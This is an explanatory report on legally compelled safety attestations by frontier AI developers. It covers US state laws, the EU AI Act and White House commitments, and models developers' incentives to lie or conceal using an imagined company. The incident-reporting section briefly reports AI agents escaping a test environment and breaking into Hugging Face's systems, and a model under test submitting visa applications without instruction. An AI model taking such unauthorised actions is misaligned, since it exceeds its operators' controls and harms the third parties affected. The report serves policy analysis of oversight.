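# Compelled safety attestations and evasion by AI developers

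## What a compelled safety attestation is

A safety attestation is an AI developer's formal statement that a fact about its safety practices is true or that it complies with a rule. The attestation is compelled when the law requires it and punishes the developer for refusing or for stating something false. Since 2025, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that put duties of this kind on the companies building the most capable AI models. Lawmakers hope these duties will make developers candid, but some developers may make false or empty statements, or work to hide violations.

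Northmere, an imagined developer, sells access to a large AI model and has published a safety framework, its own rules for assessing and reducing severe risks from its models. One rule is that staff will test every model after its last round of training to see whether it could help someone build a biological weapon. Last spring, with a release date to meet, staff ran this test on a nearly finished version, which passed. They then trained the model for two more weeks and released it without retesting it. The head of safety and four or five engineers know this, but the chief executive has only heard that testing was "basically done". The law now requires Northmere to declare that it follows its framework, and the declaration is on the chief executive's desk.

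Northmere is large enough for the duty to apply to it. All three states define a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, according to *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The heaviest duties apply to a "large frontier developer", whose corporate group also has revenue above $500 million a year.

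### Why regulators ask

The skipped test may have done no harm, but nobody outside Northmere can tell. Outsiders are usually in this position. Developers know what data went into a model, what safety problems came up along the way and how the model did on internal tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence, notes that much of this stays undisclosed. Outsiders cannot easily rebuild the knowledge, since developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The leading companies also run internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public. Some of the secrecy has good reasons behind it, such as protecting trade secrets or keeping a model secure, but outsiders cannot tell it apart from secrecy that hides bad practice.

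Regulators in older industries deal with this partly by inspecting products themselves. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) cites aviation authorities, which can carry out sweeping inspections of new aircraft technology, and financial regulators, which have privileged access to new products. Governments had nothing comparable for AI, and this lack was evident in early drafts of the European Union's AI Act, which did not address general-purpose models at all.

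Many developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but California's legislature found that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough, and gave this as its reason for making reporting mandatory (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A duty to attest also requires little work from the state, because the developer, the one party that already has the facts, has to do the investigating. At Northmere, having to sign a single sentence gives the chief executive a reason to ask her head of safety a question that no official would have known to ask.

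### The five parts of an attestation

Every attestation has a claim, a signer, a standard of knowledge that the signer must meet, a recipient, and a penalty if the claim is false. Drafters can set each separately.

The claim can be narrow or broad. "We ran the weapons test on the final version" is narrow enough that one log file could disprove it. "We follow our framework" is much broader, but people can argue about what the framework meant and whether one missed test among forty is material, that is, important enough to mislead someone who relied on the statement. "Our model is safe" is broader still, and nobody could honestly sign it, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that a system will avoid specific harms. So lawmakers ask about practice. This means that a truthful attestation can accompany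 a dangerous model if the framework is weak, and that Northmere's declaration could be false even if its model is harmless. Frameworks differ in their risk thresholds, how often they call for testing, and what the developer must do when a model crosses a threshold.

The signer may be the company or a named person. A named officer has something to lose personally, so she has a reason to ask around before signing. The difficulty at Northmere is that no one has both the authority and the knowledge. If the head of safety signs instead, colleagues who wanted the release will be watching him. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early so that a launch can go ahead.

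A law might punish only deliberate lies, careless false statements as well, or every untrue statement regardless of what the signer believed. If it punishes only deliberate lies, the chief executive's best protection is not to ask whether the statement is true, so the law perversely rewards ignorance. Many laws, including California's, have a good-faith exception, under which the state does not punish a false statement if the person who made it believed it and the belief was reasonable in the circumstances. The reasonableness condition matters a great deal in Northmere's case, because an officer who relied on "basically done" may have been sincere without being reasonable. An analysis for the California Assembly lists the exception among the changes that limited the bill's original ban on false statements.

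The recipient can be the public or a regulator, and California uses both. A public statement reaches employees, rivals and journalists, any of whom may know something that contradicts it. It also tends to be less detailed, because the developer will leave out trade secrets and anything that would help an attacker. A regulator can receive the confidential version and ask follow-up questions, but then far fewer people could notice that the statement is wrong.

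In technical standards, a statement of conformity carries no legal guarantee of its own, and the law adds a penalty. How much the penalty influences the signer depends on the detection probability, the chance that someone discovers the violation or the false attestation and can prove it. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the American advocacy group ARI, argues that California's law is weakest on detection because it contains no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the state Attorney General's suspicions. For Northmere, this means enforcement depends on half a dozen employees.

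### Publishing, certifying, auditing, licensing

People use "attestation" loosely for several related things, and one document can serve as more than one of them. The table shows how they differ.

| Act | Who does it | What it would be at Northmere |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing information | The developer | Posting the framework and the weapons-test scores |
| Attesting to a fact | The developer | Stating that staff ran the test on the final version |
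| Certifying compliance | An outside body or, in much legal usage, a company officer | Stating that Northmere met every requirement of its framework |
| Auditing | Outside examiners | Reading the logs, interviewing engineers and reporting what they find |
| Licensing | The state | Forbidding the release until Northmere has shown the result |

Northmere could publish accurate weapons-test scores from an earlier version and let readers assume they came from the final one. Brundage and colleagues note that public material rarely gives the exact conditions of an evaluation or reveals whether a company softened or withheld bad findings. An attestation closes that gap by committing the developer to a statement that is either true or false.

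"Certify" is the most confusing term. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), which gives the vocabulary of the two main international standards bodies, calls a company's attestation about itself a "declaration" and uses "certification" for an attestation by an independent third party. Electropedia's *first-party attestation*, an entry in an online technical dictionary, rejects the term "self-certification" as confusing. Lawmakers have not adopted this usage, and in many industries an officer "certifies" her own company's compliance by signing what is still an attestation. If Northmere has a consultant do the review but pays for and controls the consultant, ISO/IEC still count the work as Northmere's own.

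The standards definition also treats an attestation as the last step in a sequence. People gather evidence, review it, and decide that it demonstrates compliance before anyone issues a statement. A legal attestation can be issued without those earlier steps, because signing it doesn't guarantee that they took place. Northmere's chief executive can sign the declaration without any review, and the attestation is then empty, whether or not it is true.

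An audit is an examination, which may or may not produce a statement. Brundage and colleagues propose frontier AI audits that would give outsiders deep access to non-public information so that they could check the developer's claims directly. The policy tracker MultiState reports in *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* that Illinois, unlike California and New York, has made outside audits compulsory.

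Licensing differs from attestation in its timing. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, describes licensing as mandatory certification before release. Some people who commented to the agency wanted it for high-risk models, while others feared it would protect established companies from newcomers. Northmere would have had to satisfy the state before releasing its model under a licensing rule, whereas a duty to attest lets it decide for itself whether to release and makes it accountable for its statement afterwards.

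### False attestation, concealment and sidestepping

Northmere can tell the regulator about the skipped test before anyone finds it. This is a self-report, and some enforcement systems offer leniency, a smaller penalty, to violators who make one. The dishonest alternatives are called evasion, and they work differently enough that a rule written for one can fail to cover the others.

A false attestation is one that its maker knows, or should know, to be materially untrue. Northmere makes one if the chief executive learns about the test and signs anyway. Kolt and colleagues distinguish deliberate from inadvertent misreporting. If a technician had mislabelled the log so that every careful reader believed the test had happened, the declaration would be wrong, but it would not be a false attestation.

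Concealment is effort to lower the chance that anyone finds the violation. Economists who study law enforcement often call it avoidance. At Northmere, the head of safety might tell his engineers to discuss the missing test only by telephone, not on the company's messaging system. He would not be lying to anyone. A developer can lie or conceal without doing the other, but the two often go together because a lie gives the company one more thing to hide.

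Sidestepping means arranging activity, wording or timing so that the duty does not apply to the developer, again without any false statement. Suppose Northmere rewrites its framework before the declaration is due, promising a weapons test "at an appropriate stage of development". The chief executive can then truthfully declare that the company follows its current framework. This may be legal, but it leaves the public with a weaker promise, and a regulator who checks only for false statements will not detect it.

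### A signed file can still be false

Computer security also uses the word "attestation" in a different sense, and confusing the two would be a serious mistake. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, an internet standard by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues for recording statements about software, defines both. One is the statement of conformity described above. The other is a digital signature on a set of measurements held in a computer's hardware, which another party then checks.

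A digital signature is, roughly, a short code that the signer computes from the contents of a file using a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the code against the file, and the check fails if even one character has changed. A successful check therefore establishes that the holder of the secret key signed this exact file, but not that its contents are true. If Northmere skips a required test and then signs a document containing the sentence "we ran every test our framework requires", the signature will still pass every check.

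A record has integrity if it hasn't changed since it was signed, and it is truthful if it matched the facts when it was written. Birkholz and colleagues state that an issuer can register a false statement, by accident or on purpose, and that registration shows only who produced the statement. Issuers can also choose which statements to submit, so an intact record may be incomplete.

Integrity is still useful. In this design, a separate service records each signed statement in a log that allows additions but no deletions, and returns a receipt. Logging would not have stopped Northmere from lying in its declaration, but it would have preserved the evidence, so Northmere could not later have substituted a narrower declaration and insisted that it had never promised more.

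### Two rival expectations

Some expect a duty to attest to bring honest disclosure. Kolt and colleagues argue that if the law punished negligent or deliberate misreporting, developers would have a strong incentive to build internal processes that make good-faith reporting work. At Northmere, the chief executive, facing a possible penalty, would ask for the test log before signing. She would find the gap, order the test and report the lapse, and the next release would have a checklist.

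The rival expectation is that the duty leads violators to hide. The same paper notes that a legal obligation to disclose safety test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. A reader's comment on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues similarly that if any remark about catastrophic risk might later count as materially misleading, the safest course is to say as little as possible. The commenter admits to not knowing what works in court, and neither argument is evidence of how companies have behaved. But Northmere might conclude from what happened in the spring that it should write vaguer frameworks, run fewer tests and put less in writing.

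Both expectations could be right about different developers. The same law may lead a company with a small lapse and a careful chief executive to disclose it, and a company with a large lapse to hide it. Signs of evasion would include frameworks losing their specific promises once the law attaches penalties to them, and outside checks finding lapses that the signed statements left out. The number of lapses that developers admit is less useful, because a year with no admissions could mean that everybody complied or that everybody who hadn't complied was hiding it.

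## What the laws make AI developers state

### The perjury clause in SB 1047

In 2024 California came close to requiring AI developers to sign safety declarations. Senate Bill 1047, from State Senator Scott Wiener, would have applied to models trained with more than $100 million worth of computing power. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety and security protocol. Each year the chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have had to certify the company's compliance under penalty of perjury and send the certification to a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division.

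Opponents seized on the word "perjury". The start-up accelerator Y Combinator promoted the idea that software developers could go to jail merely for failing to anticipate misuse of their work, according to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024). Other critics said developers would have to prove their models safe and could go to prison for any mistake in the proof. Wiener answered that good-faith mistakes, wrong predictions about a model's performance, and harms that result from a model are not perjury.

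Wiener was mostly right about the law. In California, a person commits perjury by willfully stating that something is true while knowing it to be false. According to Brookings, prosecutors rarely charge the crime and even more rarely win, because intent is hard to prove, so the threat serves mostly to remind people that they must tell the truth. But California's Penal Code treats a flat assertion of something the speaker doesn't know to be true as equivalent to a knowing falsehood. An honest belief is still a defence, but an officer who has heard only that testing was "basically done" has good reason to ask for the log before swearing that staff ran every test, because she would be at greater legal risk than Wiener's reply suggests.

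The critics had a better argument about prosecutors' discretion. Some warned that an ambitious prosecutor could use the clause against companies, and a prosecution could harm an executive even if it ended in acquittal. The certification also covered much more than logs and test runs. Earlier versions of the bill required "reasonable assurance" about a model's risks, which is a judgement about the future on which competent people differ. Requiring an oath is much harder to justify for a judgement like that than for a statement that the developer ran a test. Limiting the oath to a narrower claim might have answered much of the objection.

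Wiener dropped the oath instead. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a summary by Calvin, who supported the bill, explains that the certification became a "statement of compliance" addressed to the Attorney General. Anyone who lied in it would have faced California's ordinary civil liability for submitting false documents to the government. Brookings thought the change might not matter much because perjury convictions are rare.

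Another amendment in the same package probably weakened the statement more. It let the state seek civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, so Northmere, which missed a test but injured no one, would have faced no civil penalty under the bill for that violation. The bill legislators passed still required a senior officer to sign the statement and describe how they had verified compliance. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, and California's next attempt left out the signature as well.

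### An attestation without a signature

That next attempt was SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. New York had passed its own law, and in March 2026 it replaced the text with one that closely follows California's. The wording of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shows how the design works.

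A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The Act separately forbids the developer to make "a materially false or misleading statement about its implementation of, or compliance with" the framework.

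These laws don't require anyone to sign a statement saying "we comply", so the declaration at Northmere is a simplification. But a developer that publishes rules it is legally bound to follow is, in effect, attesting to the public that it follows them.

It becomes more explicit each time the developer releases a model. By the day of release, a large developer must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took to follow its framework. If Northmere wrote that staff ran the weapons test on the final version, the claim would be false. Posting the passing score without saying which version it came from would be accurate but probably misleading, and the ban covers misleading statements too. Northmere could also leave the test out, but the state can fine a developer for publishing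 a document that doesn't meet the requirements.

The main thing these laws lack, compared with SB 1047, is a requirement that someone sign. New York requires each large developer to name three contacts for official inquiries, but none of them has to vouch for anything. A lawyer or a press officer can post the framework. Northmere's chief executive therefore never has to sign a statement herself, and she may never put her question to the head of safety.

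The developer also has a large say in what it attests to. The New York text lists ten subjects that the framework must describe in detail, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the security of unreleased models and the use of outside evaluators, but it lets the developer set the thresholds. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version within thirty days and justify the change.

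The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk covers every frontier developer, but the penalty clause applies only to large ones. A developer with less than $500 million in revenue can therefore break the rule without risking a fine under the Act.

Illinois followed when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework duty much like those of the other two states. From 2028 an independent auditor must also report each year on whether the developer has substantially complied, and the developer must publish a redacted copy. This report is an explicit attestation, though it is made by the auditor rather than the developer. The same summary lists fines for missing documents, audits and incident reports, but no separate ban on false statements. Illinois may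 therefore have to rely largely on the auditor to guard against false statements, which California and New York ban.

The European Union took a different route, and its AI Act stands beside the state laws in the table.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: AI Safety Measures Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Implied: the developer follows its published framework | Implied, as in California | Implied, plus an auditor's report on compliance | Answers to official requests; companies that sign the Code also report on each model and on their own lapses |
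| Signer | The company | The company | The company, and the auditor for the audit report | The company, through an authorised representative |
| Standard of knowledge | No liability for a statement made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances | Same as California | No separate rule on false statements in Levi and colleagues' summary | Intent or negligence |
| Recipient | The public; the state's Office of Emergency Services | The public; a new office in the Department of Financial Services | The public; the state emergency agency and the Attorney General | The European Commission's AI Office; the public sees summaries at most |
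| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties 1 January 2028 | Duties 2 August 2025; fines 2 August 2026 |

### What good faith excuses

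The good-faith exception in New York and California law covers only statements that were both sincere and reasonable. A statement would probably not be reasonable if the chief executive relied on "basically done", and it would not be sincere if the company privately doubted it, even if the evidence at the time seemed to support the statement.

The good-faith exception covers only a developer's statements. New York's penalty clause lists failure to comply with the framework as a separate violation, with no good-faith defence. If Northmere honestly and reasonably believed it had run the test, it would not be liable for saying so, but it could still owe a fine for not running it.

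A company that knows it missed the test faces the same range of fines for missing it as for lying about it. In New York, the lie might count as a later violation, which would raise the cap from $1 million to $3 million, but a court would have to decide whether two violations from one episode count as first and second. In California, the cap is $1 million per violation, a figure also given in *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026). For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. In New York, the fine depends on the severity of the violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it.

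New York does have one fine that grows daily. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the new office before they operate in the state, and the office can fine a developer $1,000 a day until it corrects false information in the statement. But the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, not safety.

### Europe's duty to answer

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of these models must assess and reduce severe risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to do this. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show by some other means that it complies with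 the Act.

A company that signs the Code gives the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, its safety framework and a report on each model it puts on the market. At least once a year, it also reviews whether it has kept to its framework, and the review must list every lapse and the reason for it. No American state asks developers for such a list. If Northmere had signed the Code, it would have to either list the missed test in its review or omit a lapse that the review must include.

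The Act also lets the Commission demand documents and information from any developer of a general-purpose model. The Commission must warn the company in the request about fines for a bad answer. A lawyer may reply for the company, but the company remains fully responsible for the reply. If the reply is incorrect, incomplete or misleading, and the company was at least negligent, the Commission can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with revenue of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million.

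European and Californian law treat honest mistakes more similarly than they appear to, since a company that made a reasonable error in good faith was probably not negligent. They differ more on incomplete information. An American developer that publishes little runs little risk of making a false statement, whereas in Europe officials can ask a developer a direct question, and a partial answer is itself punishable. The weakness of the European approach is that officials have to think of the question first.

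### The White House accord

The American federal government has relied mostly on promises. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the one-page document calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. President Trump called it "morally binding". The White House announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

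Officials and the signatories, with SpaceX now representing xAI, met on 3 December and set deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and to announce how it will put technical controls in place. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The commitment on independent boards is softer. The companies "will aim" to have an independent committee review compliance by the same January date, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

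The accord is not a compelled attestation, and a signatory that misses these dates breaks no law. But the Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that makes inaccurate claims about its safeguards or conceals known dangers, as Merken and Scarcella note. If a developer announced in January that an auditor was at work when it had hired none, the agency could treat the announcement as deceptive, whereas admitting the delay would not be a false statement.

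One proposal before the Senate would come closer to compulsion. According to Merken and Scarcella, it would let the secretary of commerce seek evidence that AI companies are taking precautions against harm, under a "duty of care" standard.

### Incident reports and the October demand

Developers must also report certain incidents within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. All three states require a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

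Very few events qualify as a "critical safety incident" under the New York text, which counts four kinds. The first two, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and loss of control of a model, count only if someone dies or is injured. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. The fourth is a model deceiving its own developer to subvert monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

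In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI software. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said that even this incident did not meet the state's reporting threshold. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) concludes that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition of a reportable incident in any of the three states. A developer that decides an event does not meet the threshold files nothing, so outsiders have no statement to check.

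In Europe, OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident, but the AI Office judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. It isn't clear that OpenAI had to report the incident. The Act defines a serious incident as one involving deaths or injuries, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property. This kind of hack may not fit any of these categories. The Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches, but Fischer and Presta note that the guidance isn't binding.

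The White House made a much broader demand on 9 October 2026, just after Anthropic told the government that a model under test had submitted twenty visa applications through the State Department's public website. The administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded with a statement to all AI companies, printed in full in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). Companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and remedy any harm, and the statement describes this "notification and remediation process" as "not optional". The task force also expects them to cooperate with law enforcement, work with the owners of affected systems and adopt safeguards against a repetition.

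The statement does not clearly create a legal duty. It rests on the government's responsibility for national security and a memorandum of understanding with the developers. It cites no statute and does not define an incident. Curi and colleagues observe that it also does not specify how the government would enforce the demand or what penalties would apply. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls it a rare attempt by this administration to exert more power over the companies. Seven weeks later, Fischer and Presta wrote that there was still no federal law that clearly requires developers to report breakouts. Developers may well comply anyway, since few will want to risk the consequences of refusing.

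The task force has since put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process, and three federal agencies have published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains the practices' central term, "control incident". One occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the controls its operator set, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. The visa applications appear to be a control incident, as does much else that the state definitions leave out. The agencies also ask for reports of near-misses.

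In November the task force urged agencies to give at least twelve months of regulatory flexibility to companies that voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The recommendation seems meant more for victims of AI-driven attacks than for the developers of the models.

The firmest federal duty is an older one, under Securities and Exchange Commission rules. Merken and Scarcella explain that a listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. Alarming behaviour in a test would not count if there was no breach and no effect on investors.

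### Compelled speech

All these American laws require companies to speak, and the First Amendment limits such requirements much as it limits censorship. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny, under which the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. Most laws fail this test. Courts review commercial disclosure requirements less strictly. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements, the Supreme Court held that a state may require sellers to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services if the requirement is reasonably related to a state interest, such as preventing deception, and isn't unduly burdensome.

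Much therefore depends on whether a safety attestation is factual and uncontroversial. The statement "We ran the weapons test on the final version" is surely factual. An assessment of whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe is closer to an opinion. The federal appeals court that covers California has twice been skeptical of compelling technology companies to state opinions.

In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that required online businesses to report on how their services might expose children to harmful material. The court held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies give opinions on a contested subject. A few weeks later, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the same court ruled against a California law that required large social media companies to tell the Attorney General how they defined and handled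 categories such as hate speech and disinformation. California had argued that the law only required transparency, but the judges thought it forced companies to take positions on politically controversial questions. The state later agreed in a settlement not to enforce the requirements about those categories.

A developer could argue that SB 53 and the RAISE Act do the same thing, since both require a company to discuss a danger whose seriousness experts dispute. The states have decent answers. Whether a post counts as hate speech is a political question, unlike the result of a weapons test. The developer also writes its own framework and picks its own thresholds, so the state isn't dictating a message. And the information is about a product the company sells and concerns physical safety. These answers are strongest for test results and steps taken, and weaker for predictions of catastrophe.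 Lawmakers therefore have reason to prefer narrow, factual claims whether they are worried about the Constitution or about verification.

The wording a law requires can also affect whether courts uphold it. In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), a federal appeals court in Washington struck down a rule that made companies describe certain products as "not found to be 'DRC conflict free'", referring to minerals that fund armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The companies still had to investigate their supply chains and file reports, but the government could not make them condemn their own goods in its words. A law that made Northmere announce "our model is not certified safe" might face the same objection, but one that made it announce "we did not repeat the test" probably would not.

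The bans on false statements are easier to defend under the First Amendment, which doesn't protect fraud. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on lying about military medals but took care to leave intact laws against perjury and lying to the government. The materiality requirement and the good-faith exception also help, because they keep the state from punishing honest disagreement about risk.

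AI companies have begun to use these arguments. In December 2025 xAI sued California over a different law, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. xAI claimed that the law compelled speech and took trade secrets. The same month President Trump signed an executive order directing the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws that might force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.

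### The signer's right to silence

The Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination gives developers little help when they must make an attestation about a lapse. The Supreme Court held in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) that corporations do not have the privilege, and under the state laws the company makes the attestation. Under *Braswell v. United States* (1988), an officer also can't refuse to hand over the company's test logs, even if they incriminate him personally.

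The privilege also applies only where a person faces a real risk of criminal prosecution. California, New York and Illinois punish violations of these laws with civil fines, so admitting a skipped test would not normally expose Northmere's staff to prosecution unless the episode also involved something like fraud. A person who has the privilege may use it only to stay silent, not as a defence to a charge of lying.

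A law that required a named signer and carried a criminal penalty, such as the first version of SB 1047, would make self-incrimination a more immediate problem. If Northmere's chief executive feared that the truth about the test would incriminate her, she would have a serious argument that the state could not make her write it down. The company would still have to answer, because the Court said in *United States v. Kordel* (1970) that a corporation must appoint an agent who can supply the information it holds without fear of self-incrimination. Northmere could comply by finding an officer who had no part in the release, but that officer would probably know the least about what happened in the spring and would have to rely on what colleagues chose to tell him.

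## The choice between complying, admitting, lying and hiding

Suppose Northmere's chief executive asks for the log and learns that staff never retested the final model. It is too late to comply for that release. She can admit the lapse, or sign the declaration anyway and try to hide it. Northmere could still have complied last spring, and whether that looked worthwhile depended partly on what it expected to lose by lying later. Economists have studied this kind of choice since the 1960s, mostly for polluters, tax evaders and ordinary criminals, and built their model in stages.

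### The expected penalty

The usual starting point is Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), first published in 1968. In Becker's model, an offender weighs the gain from an offence against the penalty multiplied by the chance of suffering it. A 30% chance of a $10 million penalty is an expected penalty of $3 million, so a developer facing it would skip a test only if doing so gained it more than $3 million.

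The state could produce the same $3 million expected penalty with a 3% chance of a $100 million fine, which Becker thought would be cheaper. *Detection Avoidance* (Sanchirico, 2006) explains that investigators use up labour that could have gone elsewhere, while a fine only moves money from the offender to the public. The efficient policy would then be to catch few offenders and fine them enormously. This requires that offenders can pay and don't mind risk, and that only the state can change the chance of detection.

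Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added the option of confessing. Suppose the state offers a fine of slightly less than $3 million to any developer that reports its own missed test, and keeps the 30% chance of a $10 million fine for the rest. Every violator that cares only about money should now report. The expected fine for skipping a test is almost unchanged, so the offer hardly weakens deterrence. Kaplow and Shavell identify two gains. The state doesn't have to detect the violators who come forward, and those violators pay a certain fine instead of risking a larger one, which anyone who dislikes risk will prefer. But in their model, as in Becker's, violators cannot change their chance of being caught.

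In *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, Malik (1990) considers violators who can hide. A higher penalty makes hiding more worthwhile. Cutting the detection probability by one percentage point saves an offender $100,000 on average when the penalty is $10 million, and $1 million when it is $100 million. Unlike a fine, money spent on hiding is a loss to society, so Malik concludes that the highest possible fine isn't necessarily the best one. Cesare Beccaria had already observed in the eighteenth century that savage punishments drive people to greater lengths to escape them, as Sanchirico notes, crediting a colleague.

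Innes (2001), in *Violator Avoidance Activities and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement*, analyzes confession and concealment together. If admitting a violation costs slightly less than hiding it and risking the penalty, a violator has no reason to hide. Innes finds two gains beyond those of Kaplow and Shavell. Violators who report themselves don't spend money on hiding, and the state can sometimes deter as much with less enforcement effort. Sanchirico points out that this requires the government to know how much each violator's efforts to hide reduce the risk of being penalized, and requires violators to confess fully. A violator might confess something small to keep investigators away from something large, which may be why companies that reported themselves to the US Environmental Protection Agency disclosed mostly minor violations.

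### A worked example

A developer that attests falsely and spends *x* on concealment faces an expected cost of

*x* + *p*(*x*)*S*

where *S* is the total penalty if the truth comes out and *p*(*x*) is the detection probability. The developer will choose the *x* that makes this sum as small as possible. It will admit the violation only if the penalty for admitting is below that minimum.

Let the chance of detection be *p*(*x*) = 0.3*e*^(−*kx*), where *x* is spending on concealment and all sums are in millions of dollars. A developer that spends nothing then has a 30% chance of detection. The number *k* measures how well concealment works. When *k* is 1, each million dollars removes about 63% of the remaining risk, and when *k* is 0.1, it removes about 10%. If the penalty is *S*, the developer should keep spending until another dollar of concealment reduces the expected penalty by only a dollar,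 which happens at *x* = ln(0.3*kS*)/*k*. If 0.3*kS* is below 1, even the first dollar isn't worth spending. These figures are illustrative, not estimates for any real company.

| Total penalty *S* | *k* | Spent on concealment | Detection probability | Expected cost of lying | Expected cost if hiding were impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 30% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.10 | 10% | 2.10 | 3.00 |
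| 100 | 1 | 3.40 | 1% | 4.40 | 30.00 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10.99 | 10% | 20.99 | 30.00 |

Higher penalties deter developers from skipping the test. A developer that would gain $2.5 million by skipping it will do so when the penalty is $10 million, because it can hide the omission, but will run the test when the penalty is $100 million. However, this tenfold increase only about doubles the cost of lying, and it cuts the chance of detection from 10% to 1%. When *k* is 1, each further tenfold increase adds just $2.3 million to that cost.

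A developer with *k* = 1 also faces the same expected penalty in both cases where it hides, because 10% of $10 million and 1% of $100 million are each $1 million. All the extra deterrence comes from what the developer spends on hiding. Innes's proposal looks attractive here because the state could set the penalty for admitting a violation at $4.3 million, which would deter almost as well as before, and collect the money that violators would otherwise have wasted on concealment.

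Making concealment less effective raises the cost of lying much more than increasing the penalty does. If *k* falls from 1 to 0.1 while the penalty stays at $100 million, detection rises from 1% to 10% and the cost of lying rises from $4.40 million to $20.99 million. Achieving the same increase through the penalty alone would require a penalty of about $1.6 quadrillion, more than ten times the world's annual output.

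Sanchirico favours this approach for similar reasons, though he warns that making concealment harder may only make violators try harder. This happens in the table, where the developer spends $10.99 million on hiding when *k* is 0.1 but only $3.40 million when *k* is 1. At a $100 million penalty, spending peaks when *k* is about 0.09 and stops once *k* falls to about 0.03. Partly effective checks might therefore deter more violations but also increase the money wasted on hiding.

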